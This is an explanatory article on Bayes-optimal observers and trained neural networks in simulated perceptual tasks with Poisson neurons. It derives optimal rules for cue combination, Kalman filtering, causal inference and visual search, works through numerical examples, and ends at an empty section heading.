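# Trained neural networks and Bayes-optimal inference in perceptual tasks with Poisson noise

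## Noisy inputs and the best possible observer

Perception involves estimating some fact about the world, such as the tilt of a line or the position of a sound, from sensory signals that vary at random. The same line shown twice evokes two different patterns of activity in visual cortex, and each pattern is compatible with a range of tilts, some more probable than others. Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating probabilities on evidence, converts a pattern of activity into a probability for every possible tilt. A Bayes-optimal observer (also called an "ideal observer" in vision science) computes these probabilities exactly and gives the answer with the lowest expected loss, so no procedure using the same signals can do better on average.

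An artificial neural network is a function with thousands of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm changes those numbers, example by example, until the outputs are close to the right answers. Unlike Bayesian inference, this process need not involve probabilities. Humans and other animals come close to the Bayesian optimum in many laboratory tasks, so neuroscientists have wanted to know what kind of network could do the same, and whether ordinary training is enough to produce one.

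In a small family of simulated tasks, researchers can check directly whether a trained network matches the best possible observer, because they can calculate the optimal answer from the input. They can't do this with photographs, because nobody knows the true probabilities behind them. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, give this as their reason for using only simple simulated inputs.

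A network might also give the optimal answers without computing any probability distribution. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, trained ordinary networks on nine tasks and concluded that probabilistic inference emerges naturally in them. Kalburge and Lengyel rebuilt three of those tasks and concluded that the networks merely recode their inputs. The dispute is almost entirely about what happens inside the networks rather than how good their answers are.

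### Poisson neurons, tuning curves and gain

The input to these networks comes from a simulated population of sensory neurons. Each neuron's spike count on a trial follows a Poisson distribution, so a neuron with a mean count of $\lambda$ fires exactly $k$ spikes with probability $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}/k!$. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. A neuron with a mean of 4 fires exactly 4 spikes on about a fifth of trials and none on about one trial in 55. In the basic model, each neuron varies independently of the others.

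Real neurons fit this description only roughly. Echeveste and Lengyel (2018), in *The Redemption of Noise*, point out that the ratio of variance to mean in cortex can shift when a stimulus appears or its contrast changes. The Poisson model has some biological support, but it is useful here mainly because it makes the optimal answer calculable.

A neuron's mean response depends on the stimulus through its tuning curve. In most of the tasks the curve is a Gaussian bump,

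$$f_i(s)=\exp\left(-\frac{(s-\phi_i)^2}{2\sigma_f^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the stimulus, $\phi_i$ is the stimulus that drives neuron $i$ hardest (its preferred stimulus), and $\sigma_f^2$ sets the width of the bump. The mean spike count is then $\lambda_i = g f_i(s)$. The factor $g$ is the gain, and it multiplies the responses of the whole population together. Raising the gain fourfold raises the mean fourfold but the standard deviation only twofold, so a high-gain population gives more reliable information.

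Contrast is a property of the stimulus, and in these models it usually sets the gain, which multiplies the cells' responses, so a faint grating produces fewer spikes than a bold one. Orhan and Ma think this multiplicative model is probably right for the effect of contrast on orientation-tuned cells in visual cortex. It is known to fail for some other cases, such as the effect of contrast on speed-tuned cells.

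In *Population codes of prior knowledge learned through environmental regularities*, Quax, Bosch and colleagues (2021) used 50 neurons with preferred stimuli spread evenly from −20 to 20 and $\sigma_f^2 = 10$. At a gain of 1, the whole population fires about 9.7 spikes on average in response to a stimulus near the middle of the range. The gain in their estimation task ranged from 0.30 to 3.2, which gives an average of roughly 3 to 31 spikes per trial. At the lowest gain, about one trial in eighteen produces no spikes.

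### From spikes to a posterior

The prior, $p(s)$, is the probability of each stimulus before any spikes are observed. The likelihood, $p(\mathbf r\mid s)$, is the probability that stimulus $s$ would produce the observed spike counts $\mathbf r$. The posterior, $p(s\mid\mathbf r)$, is the probability of each stimulus given those counts. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

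Since the neurons are independent, the likelihood is a product of Poisson probabilities, one per neuron. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(\mathbf r\mid s)=\sum_i r_i\log f_i(s)+\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)\log g-g\sum_i f_i(s)-\sum_i\log r_i!$$

Only terms that change with $s$ can affect which stimulus looks more probable, so the second and fourth terms drop out. The third also drops out if the tuning curves are evenly and closely spaced, because as the stimulus changes, some neurons respond less and their neighbors respond more, which keeps the summed response nearly constant. Quax and colleagues make this assumption. It holds well in the middle of the range but breaks down near the ends, where there are no further neurons to offset the falling responses.

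What remains is the first term. With Gaussian tuning curves it is a sum of squared distances, and completing the square gives

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma_f^2}\sum_i r_i(s-\phi_i)^2=-\frac{R}{2\sigma_f^2}\left(s-\frac{\sum_i r_i\phi_i}{R}\right)^2+\text{constant},\qquad R=\sum_i r_i .$$

This is the logarithm of a Gaussian. With a flat prior, which treats all stimuli as equally probable, the posterior is therefore also a Gaussian. Its mean is the average of the neurons' preferred stimuli, weighted by their spike counts, and its variance is $\sigma_f^2/R$, where $R$ is the total spike count. In effect, each spike is an independent measurement with variance $\sigma_f^2$, located at the preferred stimulus of the neuron that fired it, and the posterior is the result of averaging all $R$ measurements.

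If $\sigma_f^2=10$ and neurons preferring −5, 0 and 5 fire 1, 4 and 3 spikes while all the others stay silent, the total is 8 spikes and the posterior mean is $(-5+0+15)/8=1.25$. The posterior variance is $10/8=1.25$, a standard deviation of about 1.12, so the stimulus has a 95% probability of lying between about −0.9 and 3.4. Doubling every count leaves the mean at 1.25 but halves the variance to 0.625, which narrows the interval to between about −0.3 and 2.8.

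The gain $g$ does not appear in the result. An observer therefore does not need to know the contrast on a given trial, because the spike count carries all the information about reliability needed to compute the posterior. This depends on the noise being Poisson and the summed response being constant.

A prior that is not flat changes the picture a little. Quax and colleagues drew their stimuli from Gaussian priors centred on zero, with variances from 100 down to 5. For a Gaussian prior with mean $\mu_s$ and variance $\sigma_s^2$, and spikes that on their own would give mean $\mu_r$ and variance $\sigma_r^2$, the posterior mean is

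$$w\,\mu_r+(1-w)\,\mu_s,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+\sigma_r^2/\sigma_s^2},$$

where $w$ is the weight that the spikes receive against the prior.

With their narrowest prior, the 8 spikes of the example give a posterior mean of 1.0 instead of 1.25. Doubling the counts moves it to 1.11, since more spikes pull the estimate further from the prior and closer to the data. So even for a single population the best estimate can depend on gain once the prior has a shape. (With their widest prior, about one stimulus in twenty falls beyond the outermost preferred stimulus, where the summed response is no longer constant. Their optimal benchmark must be slightly off there.)

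Low gain causes a related problem. After a single spike, the posterior has a standard deviation above 3, wide enough to extend past the edge of any limited stimulus range, and with no spikes the flat-prior formula becomes zero divided by zero. Orhan and Ma warn that the formula can become particularly bad in the noisy regime they studied, so they computed their posterior means numerically. The formula is still the best guide to the kind of computation a network must perform.

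### Why the optimal observer still makes mistakes

To choose a single answer from a posterior, the observer needs a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each kind of error. For squared error, the best answer is the posterior mean. For a choice between two classes where both errors have the same penalty, the best answer is the more probable class.

Either answer can be wrong. In the example with 8 spikes, the optimal estimate is 1.25, but the true stimulus is more than one unit away on about 37% of the trials that produce those spikes. If the posterior for a class is 0.8, the optimal choice is wrong one time in five. These errors come from noise in the input, and no later processing can remove them. A network's raw error is therefore a poor measure of its quality, because it mixes errors that no observer could avoid with errors that a better network would not make.

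For continuous estimates Orhan and Ma deal with this by means of the fractional RMSE, where RMSE stands for root-mean-square error:

$$\text{fractional RMSE}=100\times\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{network}}-\text{RMSE}_{\text{optimal}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{optimal}}}.$$

A network can have a small fractional RMSE, and so be nearly as accurate as the optimal observer, without reproducing the posterior mean on each trial. For example, if the optimal observer's RMSE is 2.0 and the network's is 2.1, the fractional RMSE is 5%. Under squared error, the network's mean squared error equals the optimal observer's plus the mean squared difference between their answers. Here that is $4.41 = 4.00 + 0.41$, so the network's answers typically differ from the optimal ones by about 0.64, nearly a third of the optimal observer's own error.

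For classification tasks, the measure is information loss. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the network's output probabilities, divided by the mutual information between class and spikes. The divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the mutual information is how much information the spikes carry about the class. A network that matches the posterior exactly scores 0%, and one that ignores the input and always reports the prior scores 100%.

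Suppose two classes are equally common and every trial produces a posterior of 0.8 for one of them. The input then carries 0.278 bits about the class. A network that reports 0.7 instead of 0.8 has a divergence of 0.037 bits, an information loss of about 13%. Yet it always favours the same class as the optimal observer, so its accuracy is just as high. Overconfidence loses more information. Reporting 0.9 loses 23%, and reporting 0.99 loses over 200%, which is worse than ignoring the input. Information loss is a stricter test than accuracy because it depends on the stated degree of certainty as well as the choice.

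### The networks and what training supplies

The standard network in this literature is small. The spike counts feed into one layer of hidden units, so called because they are neither input nor output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the spike counts, adds a constant called a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In symbols,

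$$\mathbf r_{\text{hid}}=[\mathbf W_{\text{in}}\mathbf r_{\text{in}}+\mathbf b]_+,\qquad y=\mathbf w^{\mathsf T}\mathbf r_{\text{hid}}+b,$$

where the brackets with a plus sign denote the cut at zero and $y$ is the network's estimate. For tasks with two classes, a sigmoid function squeezes $y$ into the range from 0 to 1, so that the output can stand for a probability. Orhan and Ma used 200 hidden units in their main simulations, as did Quax and colleagues. With 50 input neurons and one output, such a network has about 10,400 adjustable weights and biases. Information travels in one direction only, from input to output, which makes the network feedforward.

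Some tasks unfold over time. In Kalman filtering, for example, the stimulus drifts from moment to moment and the network has to track it, which takes memory. A recurrent network supplies this by feeding the hidden layer's previous activity back into it:

$$\mathbf h_t=[\mathbf U\,\mathbf h_{t-1}+\mathbf W_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf r_t+\mathbf b]_+ .$$

Here $\mathbf h_t$ is the hidden layer's activity at step $t$, $\mathbf r_t$ contains the input spike counts at that step, and $\mathbf U$ contains the weights of the feedback connections. Whatever the network retains about earlier spikes has to pass through the term $\mathbf U\,\mathbf h_{t-1}$.

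Training starts from random weights. On each trial the simulation draws a stimulus and a gain, generates Poisson spikes, and runs them through the network. A loss function scores the output, using squared error for estimates and cross-entropy for classes. With two classes, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and gradient descent shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Quax and colleagues repeated this for 100,000 steps of 10 trials each, a million trials in all.

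The feedback consists only of the true stimulus or class label. The training data never include the posterior or the variance, and the network is never told to give more weight to reliable inputs. On a single trial, the feedback can even move the network away from the optimal answer. If the true stimulus is 3 and the spike counts are 1, 4 and 3, as in the earlier example, a network that outputs the optimal 1.25 still incurs a squared error of about 3.1, and the gradient pushes its output up towards 3. On another trial, the same spike counts may come from a stimulus of −0.5, and the gradient pushes the output down. The network can therefore learn the optimal answer only from the combined effect of these updates over many trials.

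### Networks built by hand

The idea that this kind of training might be enough came after a decade of work on networks that people had designed for the purpose. In 2006 Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget proposed probabilistic population codes, in which the activity of a population of neurons on one trial encodes a whole probability distribution over the stimulus, as the 8 spikes above encode a Gaussian with mean 1.25 and variance 1.25. Their theory treated neural noise, which had usually been considered a nuisance, as part of the code.

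Echeveste and Lengyel explain that the scheme was attractive because the circuit had to do so little. The part of the log-likelihood that matters is a weighted sum of spike counts, so adding the spikes of two populations has the same effect as multiplying their likelihoods, which is the correct way to combine independent evidence. A layer that sums its inputs is therefore enough to combine cues about one stimulus. When contrast or another nuisance variable also varies, the result requires Poisson-like noise, meaning that mean and variance scale together, and tuning curves that shift along the stimulus axis without changing shape.

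Evidence from the brain is encouraging but limited. Echeveste and Lengyel report that experiments have confirmed that a simple weighted sum can decode the stimulus from cortical activity, but with at most one nuisance variable at a time. Theoretical work suggests that a realistic mixture of nuisance variables could easily prevent this. In rival theories, the brain encodes uncertainty in other ways, such as in the variability of firing (with the mean response carrying separate information) or in specialised neurons for the prior and for the evidence.

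Summing is not enough for most tasks. Many require marginalisation, in which the observer finds the probability of the quantity of interest by adding up the probabilities over every possible value of the quantities that do not matter. For example, an object's position relative to the head is the sum of its position relative to the eye and the direction of gaze, and many pairs of those values give the same sum. *Marginalization in neural circuits with divisive normalization* (Beck, Latham and Pouget, 2011) showed that networks could handle several common cases near-optimally if their units multiplied pairs of inputs and then divided the products by a pooled measure of activity. This division, called divisive normalisation, is a form of inhibition between neighbouring neurons that physiologists have widely reported.

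Orhan and Ma object to this line of work on several grounds. Its networks were fully or partly designed by hand, and any training used large amounts of probabilistic data and explicitly probabilistic objectives, such as minimising the divergence from the true posterior. Each task also needed its own form of divisive normalisation, so a circuit built for one task would not work for another. Outside simple cue combination, the number of intermediate units grew at least with the square of the number of inputs. Two populations of 50 neurons already allow about 5,000 different pairwise products.

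*Marginalization in Random Nonlinear Neural Networks*, a 2015 conference abstract, describes a partial step towards ordinary learning, in which a network with a single hidden layer had fixed random input weights and only its output weights were trained. Simulations of a coordinate transformation showed little loss relative to optimal marginalisation. But the network was still trained to match a probability distribution, so the result did not show whether training on correct answers alone would be enough.

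Orhan and Ma removed the remaining built-in help. Every hidden unit in their main networks computes the same rectified sum whatever the task, training adjusts all the weights, and the only feedback is the correct answer. The optimal estimate for even a single population is a ratio of two sums, but these units cannot divide one spike count by another, so the network has to approximate the ratio with a couple of hundred straight-line pieces.

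## The Bayes-optimal rule for each task

In all seven main tasks in Orhan and Ma's simulations, the input comes from one or more populations of Poisson neurons, usually 50 neurons each, and Bayes' rule determines the best answer. The tasks differ in how that answer is calculated from the spikes and in how much it depends on gain.

Most of the rules use only the posterior mean and variance derived earlier for a single population with a flat prior, written here as $x=\sum_i r_i\phi_i/R$ and $v=\sigma_f^2/R$. An observer can treat $x$ as a single measurement of the stimulus with Gaussian noise of variance $v$, and gain affects these rules only through $v$.

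### Combining two cues

In cue combination, two populations respond to the same stimulus, as when a person judges the size of an object by sight and touch together. Each population has its own gain. If the prior is flat and the two populations vary independently, their log-likelihoods add, and the optimal estimate is the average over all the spikes from both:

$$\hat s=\frac{R_1x_1+R_2x_2}{R_1+R_2}.$$

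Suppose the first population fires the 8 spikes of the earlier example, with an average of 1.25, and the second fires 2 spikes with an average of 5. The combined estimate is $(10+10)/10=2.0$. With $\sigma_f^2=10$, its variance is 1.0, slightly lower than the variance of 1.25 for the first cue alone.

An observer who ignored reliability and weighted the two cues equally would answer 3.125. Over many trials with 8 and 2 spikes, this observer's mean squared error would be 1.56, compared with the optimal 1.0, giving a fractional RMSE of 25%. Ignoring the second cue would give a fractional RMSE of only 12%. Equal weighting does worse than the better cue alone whenever one cue has more than three times the variance of the other.

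Orhan and Ma use this observer, the equal-reliability model, as a standard of comparison. It decodes each cue optimally at any gain and is suboptimal only in how it combines the cues. For classification tasks, they built a counterpart by replacing the separate reliabilities in the optimal rule with one common value, chosen to minimize information loss.

Only the ratio of the two gains matters in cue combination. If both populations double their counts, to 16 and 4 spikes, the estimate is still 2.0, but if only the first doubles, it becomes $30/18=1.67$. In the main simulations, each gain took one of five values from 0.25 to 1.25, so either cue could be up to five times as informative as the other on average. The ratio changed from trial to trial, and only the spikes carried information about it.

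### Adding two positions

In coordinate transformation, the earlier example of marginalisation, the observer must estimate an object's position relative to the head. One population responds to the object's position relative to the eye, $s_1$, and another to the direction of gaze, $s_2$. The position relative to the head is $s_1 + s_2$.

With flat priors the result is simple, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means:

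$$\hat s=x_1+x_2=\frac{\sum_{i,j}r_{1i}\,r_{2j}\,(\phi_i+\phi_j)}{\sum_{i,j}r_{1i}\,r_{2j}}.$$

The expression on the right is the same quantity over a common denominator. Its numerator and denominator are both bilinear forms, meaning sums of products of one spike count from the first population and one from the second. Beck and colleagues proposed circuits that multiply inputs in pairs and then divide for this kind of rule.

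If 8 spikes with an average of 1.25 give the position relative to the eye, and 2 spikes with an average of −3 give the direction of gaze, the estimate of the head-centred position is 1.25 + (−3) = −1.75. The gaze signal is four times less reliable, but it gets equal weight because the head-centred position is the sum of the two angles. Either gain can therefore change separately without affecting the estimate. The equal-reliability model gives the same estimate as the optimal rule, so Orhan and Ma could not use it as a comparison for this task.

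Gain does affect how uncertain the answer is. The two variances add, which gives $1.25+5=6.25$ in the example. This uncertainty matters if a third population also carries information about the head-centred position. Suppose the third population fires 10 spikes with an average of 0, giving it a variance of 1. The optimal estimate then gives the sum a weight of 0.14 and comes to −0.24. If the first two populations had fired four times as many spikes, the sum would have had a weight of 0.39 and the estimate would have been −0.68.

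Orhan and Ma built two additional "modular" tasks on this principle, bringing their total to nine. In both, a network combines three populations but receives the first two only through the hidden layer of a network trained earlier on either cue combination or coordinate transformation.

### Tracking a moving stimulus

Kalman filtering is the optimal way to track a quantity that drifts at random when all the uncertainties are Gaussian. In this task, the stimulus loses a tenth of its value at each step and also shifts by a random amount with variance 1. One population responds to the stimulus, with a new gain between 0.3 and 3 at each step. Each sequence lasts 25 steps.

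The optimal observer carries forward two numbers, the posterior mean $\mu_{t-1}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{t-1}$ from the previous step. It first predicts where the stimulus has gone. The prediction has mean $m_t=0.9\,\mu_{t-1}$ and variance $P_t=0.81\,\sigma^2_{t-1}+1$. Then it combines the prediction with the new spikes as if they were two cues:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}=\frac{1}{v_t}+\frac{1}{P_t},\qquad \frac{\mu_t}{\sigma_t^2}=\frac{x_t}{v_t}+\frac{m_t}{P_t}.$$

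If the previous posterior has mean 2 and variance 1, the prediction has mean 1.8 and variance 1.81. Suppose the population then fires 30 spikes with an average of 4. With $\sigma_f^2=10$, this gives $v_t=0.33$, and the new posterior has mean 3.66 and variance 0.28. At a tenth of the gain, 3 spikes with the same average give $v_t=3.3$, and the posterior mean moves only to 2.57, with variance 1.17. The estimate from the equal-reliability model would be 2.9 in both cases.

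The difference in variance also affects the next step. The next prediction has a variance of 1.23 after the 30 spikes and 1.95 after the 3 spikes. If the next batch contains 10 spikes, the optimal observer gives them a weight of 0.55 in the first case and 0.66 in the second. So an observer who remembered the last estimate but not its uncertainty could not track the stimulus optimally, even though the task requires only the estimate.

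The recursion also works when no neuron fires. In that case $1/v_t$ and $x_t/v_t$ are both zero, so the update leaves the prediction unchanged. During a long silence the variance would rise towards 5.3, the long-run variance of the stimulus itself.

### Two classes with the same mean

The remaining tasks ask for a class, and the optimal output is a probability. This probability is easy to write in terms of the log-likelihood ratio $d$, the logarithm of the spikes' probability under the first class divided by their probability under the second. If both classes are equally common, the posterior probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, and the best choice is the first class whenever $d$ is positive.

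In the categorisation task, the observer sees one tilted line and decides which of two classes it came from. Both classes centre on the same orientation, but one covers a narrow range of orientations and the other a broad range. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* calls this the "embedded category" task and describes a version with both classes centred on horizontal. In that version, a line close to horizontal probably belongs to the narrow class and a line far from horizontal to the broad one, so the optimal observer needs two boundaries, one on each side of the centre.

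Noise moves these boundaries. If the classes have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the measurements from them have variances $\sigma_1^2+v$ and $\sigma_2^2+v$, and the log-likelihood ratio is

$$d=\frac12\log\frac{\sigma_2^2+v}{\sigma_1^2+v}-\frac{(\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2)\,x^2}{2(\sigma_1^2+v)(\sigma_2^2+v)}.$$

Setting $d=0$ gives the boundary. For class variances of 9 and 144, it lies at ±5.4 when the noise variance is 1 and at ±8.3 when the noise variance is 25. With broad tuning curves, $\sigma_f^2=100$, these noise variances correspond to 100 spikes and 4 spikes. The boundary moves outward because noise widens the narrow class proportionally far more than the broad one. A noise variance of 25 raises the variance of measurements from 9 to 34 for the narrow class, but only from 144 to 169 for the broad class. A measurement some way from the centre is then easier to explain as a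 noisy reading of a line from the narrow class.

For example, if the measured tilt is 7 and there are 100 spikes, the probability that the line belongs to the narrow class is 0.28, so the best choice is "broad". With 4 spikes, the probability is 0.56 and the best choice is "narrow". The choice changes because the same measurement is less reliable with fewer spikes.

This is unusual among classification tasks. If two equally common classes have different means but the same variance, the best boundary is halfway between the means at every noise level. An observer who always uses that boundary therefore chooses optimally, although the probabilities they report may be wrong.

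Even in the embedded task, using a fixed boundary reduces accuracy only slightly. At a noise variance of 25, the optimal observer is right on 68.4% of trials, while an observer who kept the low-noise boundary of ±5.4 would be right on 66.1%. Detecting a difference this small takes many trials.

Orhan and Ma took their gains for this task from noise levels that earlier researchers had estimated for human observers. The six values run from 0.148 to 1.6, an elevenfold range.

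### One cause or two

Cue combination assumes that both cues come from the same source, which is often uncertain. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* gives the example of a hunter who sees a branch move and hears a chirp from the same tree. If the bird shook the branch, the two signals together locate the bird better than either alone, but if the wind shook it, the branch's movement would mislead the hunter. The nervous system "must infer which signals have a common cause and only integrate those" (*Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*).

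The model has two hypotheses. Under the first, both populations respond to a single stimulus value drawn from a Gaussian prior. Under the second, each population responds to its own value, drawn independently from that same prior. Orhan and Ma's networks estimated only the probability of a common cause, not the stimulus locations.

The exact log-likelihood ratio is long, but when the prior variance $\sigma_s^2$ is much larger than the noise it comes close to

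$$d\approx\frac12\log\frac{\sigma_s^2}{v_1+v_2}-\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{2(v_1+v_2)}.$$

The first term favours a common cause, because two separate sources drawn from a broad prior would seldom be close together. Agreement between the measurements is therefore evidence for a common cause, and the evidence is stronger when the measurements are precise. The second term penalises disagreement relative to the noise.

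With a prior of mean zero and variance 100, and measurements of 0 and 4, the exact rule gives a probability of a common cause of about 0.12 if each measurement has a noise variance of 1, and about 0.59 if each has a noise variance of 4. The short formula is within about 0.02 of both values. At $\sigma_f^2=100$, these noise variances correspond to populations that fire 100 and 25 spikes each. The best answer changes from "two causes" at 100 spikes to "one cause" at 25, because noise is unlikely to produce a gap of 4 at 100 spikes but could easily do so at 25.

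When the two measurements agree, higher gain instead raises the probability of a common cause. If both measurements are 0, this probability is 0.78 at a noise variance of 4 and 0.88 at a variance of 1. More spikes make the observer more certain of whichever answer the measurements favour, so a network can't account for gain by always shifting its output in the same direction.

These figures assume that the two hypotheses start out equally probable. Models of human perception usually let these starting probabilities vary. The model in *Bayesian Causal Inference Accounts for Multisensory Filling-In at the Blind Spot* draws each measurement directly from a Gaussian distribution instead of from simulated neurons, and it includes a "causal prior" for how strongly a person expects a common cause before any stimulus appears. With a causal prior of 0.8, the first probability in the example would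 rise from 0.12 to 0.36, which still favours two causes, and the second would rise from 0.59 to 0.85.

### Odours in a mixture

Stimulus demixing asks which sources are present in a mixture. The standard illustration is smell. Each odour source releases several chemicals, called odorants, in fixed proportions, and the odorants from different sources add up:

$$o_i=\sum_k w_{ik}\,c_k\,s_k,$$

where $o_i$ is the concentration of odorant $i$, $s_k$ is 1 if source $k$ is present and 0 if it is not, $c_k$ is that source's concentration, and $w_{ik}$ is how much of odorant $i$ it releases. Orhan and Ma used four sources and four odorants, with ten Poisson neurons for each odorant. The neurons' mean counts rise in a straight line with the odorant's concentration, from a baseline that differs between neurons. Each source's concentration varied between 2 and 9, and the network had to report the probability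 that each source was present.

The task is difficult because the observer doesn't know the concentrations. Suppose two sources release the same odorant in the same proportion, with a weight of 1. An odorant concentration of 8 could come from the first source alone at 8, from the second alone at 8, or from both, for example at 3 and 5. The observer can distinguish these cases only by the other odorants, which the two sources release in different proportions, and the spikes are a noisy measure of those too. To find the probability that one source is present, the observer must consider all 16 combinations of present and absent sources and, for each combination, add up the probabilities over every possible set of concentrations.

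This task involves marginalising over more unknown quantities at once than any other in the set. Orhan and Ma give no closed-form expression for its posterior. Gain also has a different meaning here, because concentration is a property of a source rather than of a neural population, and a single source changes the activity of several populations together.

### Finding a target among varied distractors

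In visual search, the observer looks for a target, such as a line with a known tilt, among other items. Experimenters commonly make all the items equally reliable and let the observer know this. Ma, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Behavior and neural basis of near-optimal visual search*, point out that real scenes are seldom like this, and they randomly gave each item high or low reliability on every trial. Orhan and Ma do the same with four items, each with a gain of either 0.5 or 3. The distractors are heterogeneous and can have any orientation.

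The observer first computes a local log-likelihood ratio $d_i$ at each location, which compares how well the spikes there fit the target's orientation with how well they fit an orientation chosen at random. If the target is present it occupies one location, equally likely to be any of the $N$, and so the overall ratio is the average of the local ratios:

$$d=\log\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(d_i).$$

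The local ratios must be averaged before the logarithm is taken. Suppose the four local log ratios are 2, −1, −1 and −1. The ratios are then 7.39, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.37. Their average is 2.12, and its logarithm is 0.75, so the best answer is "present", with a probability of 0.68. Averaging the log ratios directly would give −0.25 and the wrong answer, "absent". A display with one target should also contain three non-targets, so the three negative log ratios are evidence against the target being at those locations but hardly any evidence against its being on the display.

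The largest local ratio alone would give $2-\log 4=0.61$ of the total 0.75, which is why researchers call such a rule a "soft max". *Predicting response time and error rates in visual search*, by Chen, Navalpakkam and Perona, also derives an ideal observer for search from Poisson neurons and gets a soft max, there over evidence that builds up with time at each location. This is some support for the rule, though not fully independent, since Vidhya Navalpakkam co-wrote both search papers.

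Gain enters through the local ratios. The neurons here have von Mises tuning curves, a circular counterpart of the Gaussian bump, and for these

$$d_i=K_i\cos 2\Delta_i-\log I_0(K_i).$$

$\Delta_i$ is the angle between the target's orientation and the orientation indicated by the spikes at location $i$. $K_i$ measures how strongly the spikes indicate that orientation, and it grows roughly in proportion to gain. $I_0$ is a modified Bessel function. The two gains differ sixfold, as do the example values $K=1$ and $K=6$ used here. An item that matches the target exactly has a local log ratio of 0.76 at $K=1$ and 1.79 at $K=6$. An item at right angles to the target has −1.24 at $K=1$ and −10.2 at $K=6$. So a reliable mismatch virtually rules out a location, but even a very reliable match is only moderate evidence, because a distractor can have the same tilt as the target.

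This can reverse the decision even when the measured orientations stay the same. For example, a display might have one item that matches the target and three at right angles to it. If $K=1$ for every item, the average of the local ratios is 0.75, which is below 1, so the best answer is "absent". If $K=6$ for every item, the average is 1.50 and the best answer is "present".

### Gain-invariant and gain-dependent tasks

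Orhan and Ma call a task gain-invariant if multiplying all the input responses by a common factor leaves the optimal output unchanged, and gain-dependent if it changes the output. Reliability can still matter in a gain-invariant task. In cue combination, for example, the optimal output depends on the ratio of the two gains, which a common factor doesn't change.

| Task | Effect of a common factor on the optimal output | Type |
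|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | None, with a flat prior | Invariant |
| Coordinate transformation | None, with flat priors | Invariant |
| Kalman filtering | New spikes get more weight against the prediction | In between |
| Categorisation | Boundary moves inward, but never inside ±5.2 in the example | In between |
| Causal inference | Disagreement counts for more, in proportion to the factor | Dependent |
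| Stimulus demixing | Larger mixtures become more probable | Dependent |
| Visual search | Local evidence grows, and the decision can reverse | Dependent |

Orhan and Ma's recursion implies that Kalman filtering is not quite invariant, although they put it in the invariant group with the other two continuous tasks. An observer who receives 3 spikes at every step should eventually give each new batch a weight of about 0.38, while one who receives 30 should eventually give it a weight of 0.78. The weights differ because the random pushes to the stimulus have a fixed variance, so extra spikes increase the precision of the new measurement more than that of the prediction.

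They add that invariance is a matter of degree and that a task's parameters can affect it, as Kalman filtering illustrates. If the pushes had a variance of 100 instead of 1, the prediction would be nearly useless at every gain. The weight on the new spikes would stay above 0.96 over the same tenfold range, so the task would be almost invariant.

Categorisation is in between for a similar reason. Once the noise is small compared with the spread of the classes, the overlap between the classes limits the observer, and more spikes cannot remove that overlap. For a measurement of 7, doubling the spike count from 100 to 200 only lowers the probability of the narrow class from 0.28 to 0.26. In the causal inference example, the same doubling lowers the probability of a common cause from 0.12 to 0.004. At low gain, where the boundary moves a long way, categorisation is much more like a gain-dependent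 task.

Demixing belongs in the dependent group because concentrations have a limited range. One source with a weight of 1 and a concentration of at most 9 can account for an odorant concentration of 8 but not one of 16. Doubling all activity above baseline can therefore change the answer from "perhaps one source" to "at least two".

### Low gain and the edges of the stimulus range

The formulas for cue combination and coordinate transformation assume a flat prior over the whole real line. No simulation can draw stimuli from such a prior, so they come from a limited range. At high gain this makes little difference, because the posterior is narrow and usually fits inside the range. At low gain the posterior often extends past an edge, and the observer has to cut off the part outside the range and average over the rest.

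If the stimulus is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10, and a single spike comes from a neuron that prefers 9, the formula with $\sigma_f^2=10$ gives an estimate of 9 and a standard deviation of 3.2. More than a third of that Gaussian lies above 10, where there are no stimuli. The optimal estimate is the mean of the part between −10 and 10, which is 7.1. With 10 spikes and the same average preferred stimulus, the optimal estimate is 8.7, and with 100 it is 9.0. If the single spike came from a neuron that prefers 12, the formula would give 12, which is outside the possible range, while the optimal estimate would be 8.1.

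Near an edge, therefore, the best estimate depends on gain even in the tasks whose formulas are gain-invariant. In cue combination, the optimal rule is also no longer linear. Orhan and Ma note this about their main simulations, and in one experiment they raised the gains to between 5 and 25 to make the rule approximately linear. In coordinate transformation, the optimal estimate now depends on the gain of each input. If one spike at 9 gives the position relative to the eye and 10 spikes with an average of −3 give the gaze direction, the formula gives 6, but the optimal answer is about 4.1 because only the first estimate is uncertain enough for the edge to affect it.

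A second problem is that the summed response falls near the outermost preferred stimuli. In the population that Quax and colleagues used, the average total at a gain of 1 drops from 9.7 spikes in the middle of the range to 5.4 at the outermost preferred value, so the total count is itself evidence about the stimulus. If the observer knew that the gain was 1, a total of 5 spikes would be about four times as probable at the edge as in the middle. But the observer does not know the gain, and 5 spikes could also come from a central stimulus at low contrast. The exact posterior therefore has to average over all possible gains, weighted by their probability.

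The other rules avoid some of these problems. In categorisation, causal inference and Kalman filtering, the stimuli have Gaussian distributions, which have no edges. With no spikes, the formulas for categorisation and causal inference correctly give a probability of one half. Orientation in the search task is circular, so it has no edges either. These rules still depend on the summed response being constant, which is not true for a stimulus far enough out in the tail of a Gaussian.

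For the continuous tasks with bounded stimuli, the remedy is to compute the posterior mean numerically, as Orhan and Ma did. One simple way is to lay a fine grid of stimulus values over the permitted range, multiply the likelihood of the observed spikes by the prior at each value, scale the products to sum to one, and average the stimulus values using the scaled products as weights. With a single unknown stimulus, this takes a few hundred evaluations per trial. The resulting posterior mean is the correct standard for scoring a network at low gain, where even a network that had learned the short formula perfectly would perform worse.

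## What theory predicts that training will produce

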